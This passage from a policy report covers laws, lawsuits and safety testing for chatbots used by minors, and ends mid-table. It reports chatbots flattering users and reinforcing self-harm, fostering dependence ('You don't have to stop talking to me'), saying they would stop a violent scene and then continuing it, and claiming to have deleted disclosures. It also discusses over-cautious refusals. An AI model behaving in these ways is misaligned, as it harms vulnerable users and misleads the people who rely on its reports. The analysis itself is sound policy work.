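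To close a gap in the Online Safety Act, the British government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The change wouldn't cover a chatbot that tells a lonely teenager it loves her, because that isn't illegal content in Britain, but New York's law forbids it. China's draft comes closest to New York's law in treating emotional dependence as a harm in itself, but it called for closer attention to users' feelings, while New York restricts what a chatbot may ask or remember about them.

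### The case for legal restrictions

The main argument for restricting products instead of informing people is that children can't properly assess the risk. A 13-year-old may know that a chatbot is software but not realise, as many adults don't, that its praise comes from training that rewarded pleasing people. Warnings about sycophancy did little to make adults reconsider their views, and there is little reason to expect them to work better on children. Parents can help, but many never link an account or see the conversations.

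Supporters also argue that companies can withdraw voluntary measures. OpenAI could rewrite its launch rules and its principles for teenagers at any time, and it released GPT-5.6 Sol despite the model's worse result on a self-harm test. Character.AI could reopen its chats to minors if it thought competitors were taking its young users. A law reduces that temptation somewhat because it applies to competitors too.

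*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, recommends industry self-regulation alongside a few targeted laws. It opposes bans for minors, content restrictions and time limits, and warns policymakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy". That phrase is too dismissive, given the Oxford findings on warm models. ITIF's objection to blunt rules is stronger, because forbidding a chatbot from ever praising a child would not obviously make it safer than allowing honest praise.

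Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes federal rules that would require statements that chatbots aren't sentient, ban game-like rewards, and require protocols that pause a conversation about self-harm and direct the user to help. These rules would make it harder for companies to withdraw voluntary measures. They are similar to the milder state laws and much less demanding than Connecticut's or New York's.

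### Free speech

Critics argue that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, said of the KIDS Act that the government may punish people who misuse a means of communication but may not "redesign the architecture of the places we use for speech". Tech:NYC, a trade group that includes Google and Meta, says S9051B's vague wording raises similar concerns, according to Brinsa.

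Two Supreme Court decisions suggest that whether these laws are constitutional depends on the feature they restrict. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, because children have free-speech rights and the state had not shown that the games caused harm. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. It applied a less demanding test because states may keep sexual material from children.

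*Paxton* helps states that restrict explicit roleplay, but it offers much less support for a ban on personal opinions or flattery, which are ordinary parts of lawful conversation. A state could reply that it is regulating a product, and that no person is expressing an opinion when a chatbot claims to prefer a poem. Courts have not settled this. In May 2025, at an early stage of the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech, but that decision doesn't bind other courts.

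Companies are likely to challenge the new laws in court. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that NetChoice, a technology trade group, has already asked a federal judge to strike down New York's law requiring warning labels on social media, citing a Colorado measure that another court blocked. That case concerns compelled warnings, not chatbot features. If a court found part of S9051B unconstitutional, the rest would survive because the law allows judges to remove individual provisions. New York could, for example, lose its rule on flattery but keep those on self-harm, secrecy and sexual content.

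### Identity checks

Any law that treats children differently gives companies a reason to find out who is a child. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the KIDS Act would push services towards checking driving licences and passports or scanning faces, even though it doesn't expressly require age verification. Adults would lose some privacy, and some people without documents could lose access to features they are entitled to use. An adult who wants to discuss an illness or her sexuality may settle for a version restricted to protect children rather than have her age checked.

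New York's rules on deletion and alternatives to government identification address part of this objection. ITIF prefers a "child flag", a device setting that a parent turns on to signal to apps that the user is a child. Starting in January 2027, California will require operating systems to pass age information to apps. A flag lets most adults avoid an age check, but like parental controls, it depends on parents to set it, and it fails when a child borrows a phone without the flag.

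A state could reduce the need for age checks by applying some rules to users of all ages, since nobody benefits from a chatbot that encourages self-harm or pretends to hold a medical licence. Age would then matter only for features that adults may reasonably want, such as romance, explicit material or a long memory.

### Lost benefits

ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) argues that AI companions can give people a safe place to explore parts of their personality and can tutor students without judging them. The Business Council of New York State warns that poorer students, who may use AI because they can't afford a tutor, would suffer most if companies withdrew educational tools. Tech:NYC makes a similar point about homework and coding help.

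These predictions come from groups that oppose the restrictions. S9051B doesn't forbid a chatbot to explain fractions, and a chatbot can tutor well without pretending to be a friend. But a company facing large penalties and vague rules might stop serving minors in New York. Even a company that continues to serve them might have to stop its tutor from using what a student said last week about her dyslexia. Better definitions and a safety exception would preserve most of the benefits without permitting simulated romance.

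Companionship is a harder case because the law removes it on purpose. As with Character.AI's ban, some isolated teenagers may lose real comfort. The evidence for that comfort is too limited to outweigh the risks for children, but companies should withdraw companionship features gradually.

### Conflicting state rules

Many of the differences between state chatbot laws are only an inconvenience, because a company can meet the strictest rule everywhere, though companies complain that they can't follow a different law in every state. If one state requires a notice every hour and another every three hours, an hourly notice satisfies both. A company can also comply with both California's new SB 1119, which requires risk assessments and audits, and New York's ban on particular outputs, though at some expense.

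A few rules may conflict. Oregon requires further intervention for a user who continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. If a user returns three days later and is still expressing such thoughts, the chatbot may need a stored memory of the first conversation to detect that she has already received those resources. In New York, using that memory may be unlawful unless the company has established that she is an adult. The company would have to run different safety systems in the two states, and might apply the wrong one to a teenager travelling between them.

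A federal minimum would reduce the number of differences between state laws and could still let states go further. It would resolve a conflict like this one only if Congress also set a common rule on when a chatbot may use a child's past disclosures to protect her.

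## Lawsuits, regulators and liability

State chatbot laws mostly govern what companies do from now on. People already harmed generally have to rely on much older law about dangerous products, carelessness and misleading claims, which courts have only begun to apply to chatbots.

### What a claimant has to prove

Families usually bring several claims over the same events, in case a court rejects some of them. The details vary by state, but the main claims work roughly like this:

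| Claim | What the claimant must show about the company or product | What the claimant must show about cause |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits when a safer design was feasible | The defect was a substantial cause of the injury |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a risk that users wouldn't recognise, and did not warn them adequately | The user, or a parent, would have acted differently after a proper warning |
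| Negligence | The company owed the user a duty of care and was less careful than a reasonable company would have been | Reasonable care would have prevented the injury |
| Deceptive practices | The company misled consumers about something that mattered to them | A private claimant usually has to show a resulting loss, but a state often doesn't |

Claims about defective design usually rest on strict liability, which makes a company liable for harm caused by its product even if it took all reasonable care. The claimant still has to show that the design was defective and that a chatbot counts as a product. Calvert (2026) points out in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that chatbots' status as products is disputed, because they could instead be services that deliver speech.

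A failure-to-warn claim may fail if the plaintiff can't show that a warning would have prevented the harm. In the experiment on sycophancy warnings, people who read one were hardly more willing to reconsider their quarrels, so a company could argue that a banner would have changed nothing. A parent who sues can answer this argument better than a user can, because a mother who knew how the chatbot talked to her son could have taken away his phone.

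Cause is difficult in the other claims too. A civil court asks whether the product more likely than not caused the injury, and a simple calculation shows how badly that test can fit this kind of harm. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 people in some group would become psychotic in a given year anyway, and that heavy use of a flattering chatbot raises the figure to 3. The chatbot is then responsible for one case in three. If the claimants had no other evidence, each would have a 33% chance of being one of those cases, and all of them would lose. If the chatbot raised the figure to 5, its share would be

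(5 − 2) ÷ 5 = 60%,

and every claimant would win, including the 40% who would have become ill without it. Nobody knows the real figures. Chat transcripts matter so much in these cases because they offer evidence about one person rather than a group.

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. Exceptions include cases where the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide or caused the mental illness that led to it. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court ruled that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they had advised. A chatbot company could compare its product to those counsellors, but the comparison is weaker against a claim of defective design, because the company designed the chatbot and sold it to millions of people, which has no equivalent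 in church counselling.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024, eight months after her son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14. He had been talking to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. She alleged that the chatbot's manipulative, human-like design had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

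Google was a defendant because Character.AI's founders had worked there on LaMDA, an earlier conversational model. The families' lawyers claimed that the founders developed Character.AI's underlying technology at Google and left after it refused to release their chatbot (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Google rehired them in August 2024 in a $2.7 billion deal that also licensed some of the startup's technology. Google argued that it had neither made nor run the app.

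Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its chatbot's words were protected speech and that the app was not a product. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including those against Google. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She also allowed the product claims where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not the ideas expressed in conversations. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply to sycophancy, because it results from how a chatbot is trained but users encounter it only in what the chatbot says.

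At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so Conway made no finding about what caused Sewell's death. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and others, including cases from Colorado, Texas and New York. The claims ranged from negligence to wrongful death. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed Garcia's case in October 2026, after the settlement, so no jury will decide in this case what caused Sewell's death.

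### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a California state court in August 2025, four months after their son's death. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT became his "closest confidant", validated his most self-destructive thoughts and worked to displace his family. The Raines later added an allegation that OpenAI had loosened its rules on self-harm conversations in the year before he died. Their claims include strict product liability and negligence.

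OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer, as Calvert describes it, the company cites problems he already had, its safety measures and ChatGPT's repeated refusals to answer some of his questions. It says ChatGPT directed him to crisis lines and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI has also argued that he broke its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

The 100 referrals could help either side. They are evidence that the crisis protocol worked as OpenAI designed it, and that ChatGPT did not simply encourage Adam Raine. But they also suggest that the software repeatedly detected signs of danger, and the Raines can ask why it did not end the conversations. A jury would need to read the exchanges around those referrals, which is why the two sides disagree over selective quotation.

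By late October 2026, neither this case nor any other had led to a finding of liability, according to Moen's review of court dockets. Lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI in California in November 2025, and Tech Justice Law (2026), the group that Meetali Jain directs, announced three more in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Some of the newer cases concern adults. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions. OpenAI can argue that his existing illness caused the harm, but his diagnosis doesn't defeat the claim, because a company can also be liable for making an existing illness worse.

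Other suits involve harm to third parties. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports on a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That defence will be harder to use in suicide cases where the company's own classifiers flagged the danger.

### Whether lawsuits led to product changes

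Several safeguards appeared soon after a suit or an investigation.

| Legal event | Product change that followed | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia sues Character.AI, 22 October 2024 | Character.AI announces new protections for minors | Same day |
| The Raines sue OpenAI, 26 August 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls, 29 September | 34 days |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots, 11 September 2025 | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for minors, 29 October | 48 days |

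The pattern is weak evidence that legal pressure works. Character.AI can't have designed its first set of protections on the day it was sued, so it may have expected the suit or held back finished work until it needed good news. The company also faced political pressure. Senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar AI companions for minors, the day before Character.AI announced its own ban, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) mentions growing pressure from lawmakers alongside the lawsuits.

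A lawsuit also creates publicity, which can lead a company to act even without legal pressure. Public reaction led OpenAI to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, four months before the Raines sued. Internal emails could show why a company acted, and claimants can demand them before a trial, but the public rarely sees them when a case settles early.

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, and OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update that it later rolled back on 24 April, so that update can't have played any part in his death. GPT-4o was already sycophantic before the update, and remained so after the rollback. That older sycophancy could have played a part, but the dates don't show that the earlier version caused his death.

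In federal court, a claimant can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that a product was defective or that its maker was negligent, partly because companies might otherwise delay repairs. California applies this rule to negligence claims but not to strict liability claims, so the Raines could probably show a jury OpenAI's later safeguards to support their strict liability claim about ChatGPT's design, but not to prove negligence.

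### What public bodies have done

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for safety, limit children's use and make money from engagement. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies had to answer but faced no penalty for what their answers revealed. The FTC can publish a report on such a study or open separate enforcement cases. In February 2026, Calvert expected the inquiry to keep up the pressure on companies.

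State attorneys general have addressed sycophancy more directly. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for safety tests before launch, independent audits, procedures for recalling a faulty model and notices to users exposed to harmful outputs. They wanted the companies to commit by 16 January 2026. Several of these requests go further than any state's chatbot law. The letter isn't binding, but it could make it harder for the companies to say later that they didn't know about the risk.

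Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, the day after news of the company's settlements. The Commonwealth of Kentucky's *Complaint* (2026) calls the app defective and unreasonably dangerous. It alleges that the company failed to warn users and promoted the app as harmless entertainment while exposing children to sexual and violent conversations. To show that the founders knew of the danger, it cites Google's decision not to release LaMDA and an interview in which co-founder Noam Shazeer recalled wanting to "launch as fast as we can".

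Kentucky also alleges that Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors changed little, because a child could enter a false date of birth. The state adds that Stories, a feature the company kept for teenagers, allowed explicit and romantic scenarios. If true, these allegations would undermine the company's best evidence that it had reformed.

Pennsylvania has also sued Character.AI, alleging that a character presented itself as a licensed medical professional. A state can bring such a case without finding an injured patient, because the false claim is itself the offence. Public enforcement therefore works better than private lawsuits when a chatbot misleads many people but the effect on any one of them is hard to prove.

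Neither state had won a judgment against Character.AI when the company filed for bankruptcy. A bankruptcy filing halts most private lawsuits against a company, but a state can generally continue a case that enforces its consumer protection laws. The state can seek an order requiring changes to the product, but it has to collect any penalty through the bankruptcy court alongside other creditors.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

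Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 protection on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets an American company keep operating while a court supervises its debts or, as here, the sale of its assets. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), the chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and attributed its failure to high development costs.

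The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so it might well have failed even without the lawsuits. They can't have helped, since they cost money and made the company harder to sell.

The auction ended with two deals, which Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney would pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology and for some legal claims that Character.AI holds. Another company, Smirks and Pangs, would take over the app, the brand and the models for more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI hopes to complete them around the end of that month.

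Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to the court notice reproduced in the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on those terms generally gets the technology without responsibility for earlier injuries, and people who were harmed have to claim against the money left in the old company.

There may be little money for people with injury claims. The two deals would bring in $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company's stated debt. If the company kept losing money at the earlier rate from the filing until the end of December, it would use up another $21 million to $24 million. Bankruptcy costs and any secured lenders are paid first, and injury claims usually share what remains with other unsecured debts. Hypothetically, if $10 million remained for $200 million of these debts,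 each creditor would get five cents on the dollar.

Insurance might add to that, and families can still pursue other defendants. In a 2024 case about the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, the Supreme Court ruled that a Chapter 11 plan can't release claims against parties that aren't bankrupt without the claimants' consent. Character.AI's bankruptcy therefore shouldn't force families to give up claims against Google or the founders, though families who settled may have already done so. Those settlements are confidential, so outsiders also can't tell whether the families received all their money before the filing.

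*Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) relays a WIRED report that Disney asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy so that Disney could acquire its technology without the legal claims. A year earlier, Disney had demanded that the company remove Disney characters from the app, complaining that some chatbots were sexually exploitative.

The arrangement is defensible because a buyer who had to take on unknown claims would pay less or walk away, leaving injured people to share a smaller sum. The new owner will also be responsible for any harm it causes after it takes over. People with older injuries who haven't yet connected them to the app are likely to lose out. They might be able to argue that they never received proper notice of the sale. In 2016, an appeals court in New York accepted that argument from some owners of General Motors cars with faulty ignition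 switches, but courts in Delaware don't have to follow its decision.

The bankruptcy suggests that the threat of liability may not deter startups. Google's deal with Character.AI was worth about 60 times the cash raised at the auction, and it closed two months before Garcia filed the first suit. A founder could conclude that a startup can release a risky product, sell its most valuable parts early and leave claimants with very little. Liability is a stronger deterrent for Google or OpenAI, which can't easily escape a judgment by running out of money. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring smaller companies to carry insurance, as many states do for drivers.

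Users' conversations are also part of the sale. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that attorneys general asked the judge to deal with privacy and the protection of minors first. According to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026), the company's standard sale contract included none of the nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia. The company has since said that it won't transfer under-18 accounts or their data, and that the buyer needs the adult chats to keep the service running.

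Character.AI's models may have been trained on children's chats. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company trained the models. The attorneys general cite earlier FTC cases as precedents. In 2022, for example, the FTC required the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app, to destroy models built with data it had collected from children under 13. Such an order would deter a company whose main asset is a model more than a fine would. But somebody should keep a secure copy of the chats, because injured users may need them as evidence.

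### Negligence, a duty of care and strict liability compared

Advocates and legislators have proposed two main changes to make claims easier. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for a federal duty of care that would require companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test their products for safety with minors and publish the results. New Jersey's bill A5607 would instead impose strict liability. A provider would have a duty to ensure that its chatbot doesn't injure a user and could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care (Giella, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, 2026).

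Suppose a 16-year-old in New Jersey talks to a general-purpose chatbot for three hours every night. Over two months, it agrees with her growing belief that license plates contain messages for her, and she is hospitalized. Before launch, the company tested the model for sycophancy in short conversations, and it passed. The company's researchers had warned that the model grew more agreeable in long conversations, but testing those would have delayed the launch by two weeks. Her doctor thinks the chatbot made her illness worse, but her mother has bipolar disorder, so she may already have been at higher risk.

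In a negligence claim, her family would have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that a reasonable company would have run the longer tests, and that those tests would have led to a fix that spared her at least some of the harm. The researchers' warning is excellent evidence that the company was careless, but the family can use it only if they learn of it.

The federal duty of care would settle the first point in her favour and make the second easier to prove, because the family could compare the published test results with what the law required. A regulator with power to enforce the duty could also act before anyone fell ill. The family would still have to prove that the missing tests made a difference to her.

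Under A5607, the family would need to prove that the chatbot caused her injury. Whether the company had been careful would not matter. The three rules can lead to different results if the facts change.

| Facts | Negligence | Federal duty of care for minors | A5607 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Good evidence of carelessness, but cause is disputed | Carelessness is easier to prove, but cause is disputed | Only cause and injury are disputed |
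| The company tested long conversations and fixed every fault it found | The family probably loses | The family probably loses | The family can still win |
| She would have become just as ill without the chatbot | The family loses | The family loses, but a regulator could still penalise the company for missing tests | The family loses |
| She is 30, not 16 | Little change | The duty doesn't apply | Little change |

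Under A5607, a claimant would not have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable precautions, which the company's documents could show. The claimant would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm, which those documents often can't show. The bill would help claimants most when the transcript is damning but the company took reasonable precautions, and much less when their illness has several plausible causes.

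The bill also covers businesses that distribute chatbots, so the maker of a small homework app could be liable for a model it can't retrain. Violations of the bill's specific requirements could bring penalties of $5,000 each. The bill cleared its first committee on 19 October 2026 by five votes to one, with one member not voting, and is now before the Assembly Appropriations Committee. A rival New Jersey bill, A5090, sets penalties of $20,000 per violation but gives companies a defence if they made reasonable efforts to prevent the harm.

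A duty of care backed by published tests seems the better starting point for general assistants, since it rewards the precautions that legislators want and doesn't require an injured user to find out what the company knew. It should cover adults as well, because many reported delusional spirals involve them. Strict liability is easier to justify for products such as companion apps that encourage children to form attachments. A company that is liable only for carelessness has little reason to worry about harm that reasonable care doesn't prevent. Strict liability makes the company responsible for that harm too, so it has to consider whether to offer the product to children at all.

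### Arguments for and against relying on liability

Liability can compensate people who are harmed, which most of the other responses can't do. It also covers harms that statutes don't mention, and it applies to adults, whom the state chatbot laws protect much less than minors. Companies know far more about their products than legislators do, and having to pay for injuries gives them a reason to use that knowledge to prevent them.

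Critics reply that courts can't reliably tell which injuries a chatbot caused. Companies may escape responsibility for harm they caused if judges demand strong proof, or pay for illnesses that would have happened anyway if sympathy guides juries. This is a serious objection to using lawsuits alone, but it is less serious for cases brought by states, which can often obtain an order or a penalty without proving that anyone fell ill.

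Calvert believes the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. If courts agree, he expects most negligence and similar claims to fail unless the words meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) gives this view some support. In that case, a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who were poisoned after relying on its mushroom guide. The court did not treat the ideas in a book as a product, but it distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools.

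A chatbot resembles both a book and a product. Its explanation of a philosopher is much like a book's, while the reward signal that makes it agree with a frightened user is an engineering choice. Judge Conway's approach, which allows claims about design but not about ideas, is probably the best available compromise, though companies will argue that any change to the design changes what the chatbot writes.

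Liability might also make chatbots too cautious. A company can be sued if its chatbot harms one distressed user but gains little if it comforts a hundred others, so its lawyers may prefer a model that gives a helpline number and ends the conversation, even with someone who has nobody else to talk to. A duty of care handles this problem better than strict liability if courts also count abrupt refusals as a failure of care.

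Most successful claims may end like Garcia's, with a payment and no public findings. Character.AI and the families' law firm issued a joint statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenage safety, but that praise is hard to evaluate without the terms of the deal. Families have good reasons to settle, including money, speed and avoiding a trial about their child's private life, and it would be wrong to make them continue a lawsuit for other people's benefit.

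A law could let the parties to a settlement keep the payment private while requiring the company to disclose any safety changes it promised and any evidence of danger it handed over. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act is already a version of this. It makes an agreement unenforceable if it conceals a "public hazard", which can include a product that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. Someone would still have to show that a chatbot meets that definition, and a settlement avoids the trial where a court might have decided whether the chatbot caused an injury.

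## Testing whether a response worked

A company can introduce a safeguard that doesn't change its chatbot's behaviour, or improve the behaviour without preventing any harm. In one small example, OpenAI added the homework reminders it had announced for ChatGPT for Teens, but the chatbot still completed assignments. When testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute asked ChatGPT to complete school assignments with Study mode off, it showed a reminder about tutoring in 91% of runs. It completed the assignment in all 80 runs, compared with about 80% of runs before the launch.

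Judging a response means answering three separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Evidence that can't |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company carry out the measure? | Inspection of the product, internal records, an audit | An announcement |
| Did the chatbot behave differently? | The same test before and after, or samples of real conversations | A list of new features |
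| Were fewer people harmed? | Health and wellbeing among users who got the measure and similar users who didn't | Better test scores, fewer news stories |

Most of the published evidence is about behaviour.

### The October 2026 test of ChatGPT for Teens

The most detailed outside test of a company's response is the institute's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, published on 7 October 2026. Its staff ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest after the launch, between 25 August and 28 September. Most of the accounts gave ages from 13 to 17, and some were linked to a parent's account.

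Before the crisis tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged that 201 of 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. Testers then counted a reply as a referral if it named a helpline, a specific medical or mental health professional, or a general medical resource.

| Share of replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gave any referral | 77% | 74% |
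| Named a crisis helpline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Named a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed 26% of the referrals that the psychiatrists thought necessary, compared with 23% before. Most of the problem therefore predated the teen mode, which did not fix it.

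The Youth AI Safety Institute also tests for five severe harms and expects a product to respond correctly to at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating. The institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* says the threshold is high because a single miss can be fatal. That is reasonable, but a chatbot could pass by giving everyone a helpline number. ChatGPT showed some of this tendency when it offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed one.

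The changes differed by subject. Helplines appeared in 63% of replies about depression before the launch and 3% afterwards. The share fell from 64% to 32% for psychosis and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. For suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, though 88% of replies on that subject included some kind of referral in both periods.

ChatGPT's replies to the same prompts also became about half as long but harder to read, rising from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level. Before the launch, nearly all replies to the 201 prompts contained a question, often to check whether the user was in immediate danger, but afterwards only 13% did. Asking fewer questions might make users less inclined to keep chatting, but a chatbot that doesn't ask whether a teenager is safe will miss information it needs.

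To test parental alerts, staff created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each one to a parent's. They posed as teenagers in crisis and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. None triggered an alert.

Accounts that testers used for weeks produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of testing on the relevant subject, but didn't give the time of the conversation. By comparison, the institute had found that some mental health apps for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

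Several protections worked. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, and it generally did not provide instructions for self-harm or extreme dieting. Clinicians judged much of its crisis advice sound, and the helplines it named were current. When testers described a threat from another person, it reliably suggested turning to a trusted adult.

ChatGPT was less reliable when the user's relationship with it was the problem. When told that friends thought the user talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," as it had before the launch. It also said it would not take part in a violent scene, then continued it. After one tester described signs of psychosis and then claimed to be joking, ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult. Only two break reminders appeared in nearly 2,000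 prompts.

The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests show that the safeguards work.

### OpenAI's objections and the weaknesses of the test

OpenAI disputes the findings, saying that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). It told the institute that accounts must stay linked for about three hours before alerts can start. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, but did not say how many.

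This objection weakens the institute's conclusion that alerts depend on weeks of account history. An account that someone has used for weeks has also been linked for more than three hours, so the delay alone could explain much of the pattern. If only six of the new accounts were ready, an absence of alerts would still be compatible with a system that sends one in up to 39% of such cases, since

(1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 5%.

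The delay is still a weakness in the product, especially for a parent who links an account because they are urgently worried. OpenAI added a mention of the delay to a help page only after reviewing the assessment. The objection also has little bearing on the missed referrals, which occurred in the chat itself.

Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, reports two other objections from OpenAI. The company says age prediction can take up to two weeks, with some extra protection for users in the meantime, while the institute tried to trigger it for seven days. OpenAI also says its larger-scale data show more helpline information reaching under-18s during the period. Both sides could be right about helplines, since ChatGPT might have shown them more often in ordinary use but less often in reply to the institute's prompts. Outsiders can't check this without OpenAI's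 figures, including how many teenagers needed a helpline.

A more basic problem with comparing the two periods is that OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday models with GPT-5.6 on 6 August, during the first period. The new model had already done worse than its predecessor in OpenAI's own test on self-harm, so the fall in helpline referrals may have come from the model change rather than the teen settings. The institute acknowledges that model changes could have affected the comparison. It did not calculate how often different testers gave the same reply the same score.

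A comparison group would have helped. Suppose testers had sent the same prompts from adult accounts and found that the share of replies naming a helpline fell from 30% to 22%. Something other than the teen mode would then probably have caused about eight points of the ten-point fall on teen accounts, leaving only two points that the teen mode might explain.

The institute's funding could also bias its results. It receives money from technology companies, including OpenAI, but says it keeps full editorial control. Its harsh rating gives little sign that the funding made it lenient. But the institute belongs to a group that campaigns on children's technology, so outside researchers should be able to repeat its tests. There is good evidence that ChatGPT misses many referrals, but much weaker evidence that the teen mode made matters worse.

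### How many tests are enough

Whether a product meets a 95% standard depends on the number of tests as well as the score. Suppose that a chatbot gives a correct referral in 93 of 100 conversations. Another 100 conversations of the same kind would probably give a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval allows for this by giving a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, about 95% of such ranges contain the true rate. One standard method, the Wilson interval, is

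(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of tests and *z* is 1.96.

| Correct referrals | Observed rate | 95% interval | Does it meet a 95% standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 of 100 | 93% | 86% to 97% | Impossible to tell |
| 930 of 1,000 | 93% | 91% to 94% | No |
| 970 of 1,000 | 97% | 96% to 98% | Yes |

With 100 tests, the chatbot could be failing as often as one time in seven or as rarely as one time in 30. That isn't enough evidence for a company to call the result close to the standard, or for a critic to call it a failure.

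ChatGPT's rate of 74% on the 201 prompts has a confidence interval of about 68% to 80%, far below 95%. But the fall from 77% to 74% could easily be chance. The fall in helpline referrals, from 33% to 23%, is less likely to be chance, although by a rough calculation the true fall could be anywhere from one to 19 percentage points.

These intervals are valid only if the tests are independent. The institute left ChatGPT's memory on and sent hundreds of prompts from the same accounts, so earlier conversations may have affected later replies. For example, a chatbot that had just given a helpline number might not repeat it. The intervals also don't account for any difference between the prompts and what teenagers write.

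### How OpenAI measured its own update

OpenAI measured its October 2025 update to GPT-5 in three ways and published the results. It estimated how replies changed in live traffic, asked clinicians to judge replies in difficult conversations, and used an automated grader on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area tested.

| Area | Fall in undesired replies in live traffic | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Replies that passed the automated test, August and October versions |
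|---|---|---|---|
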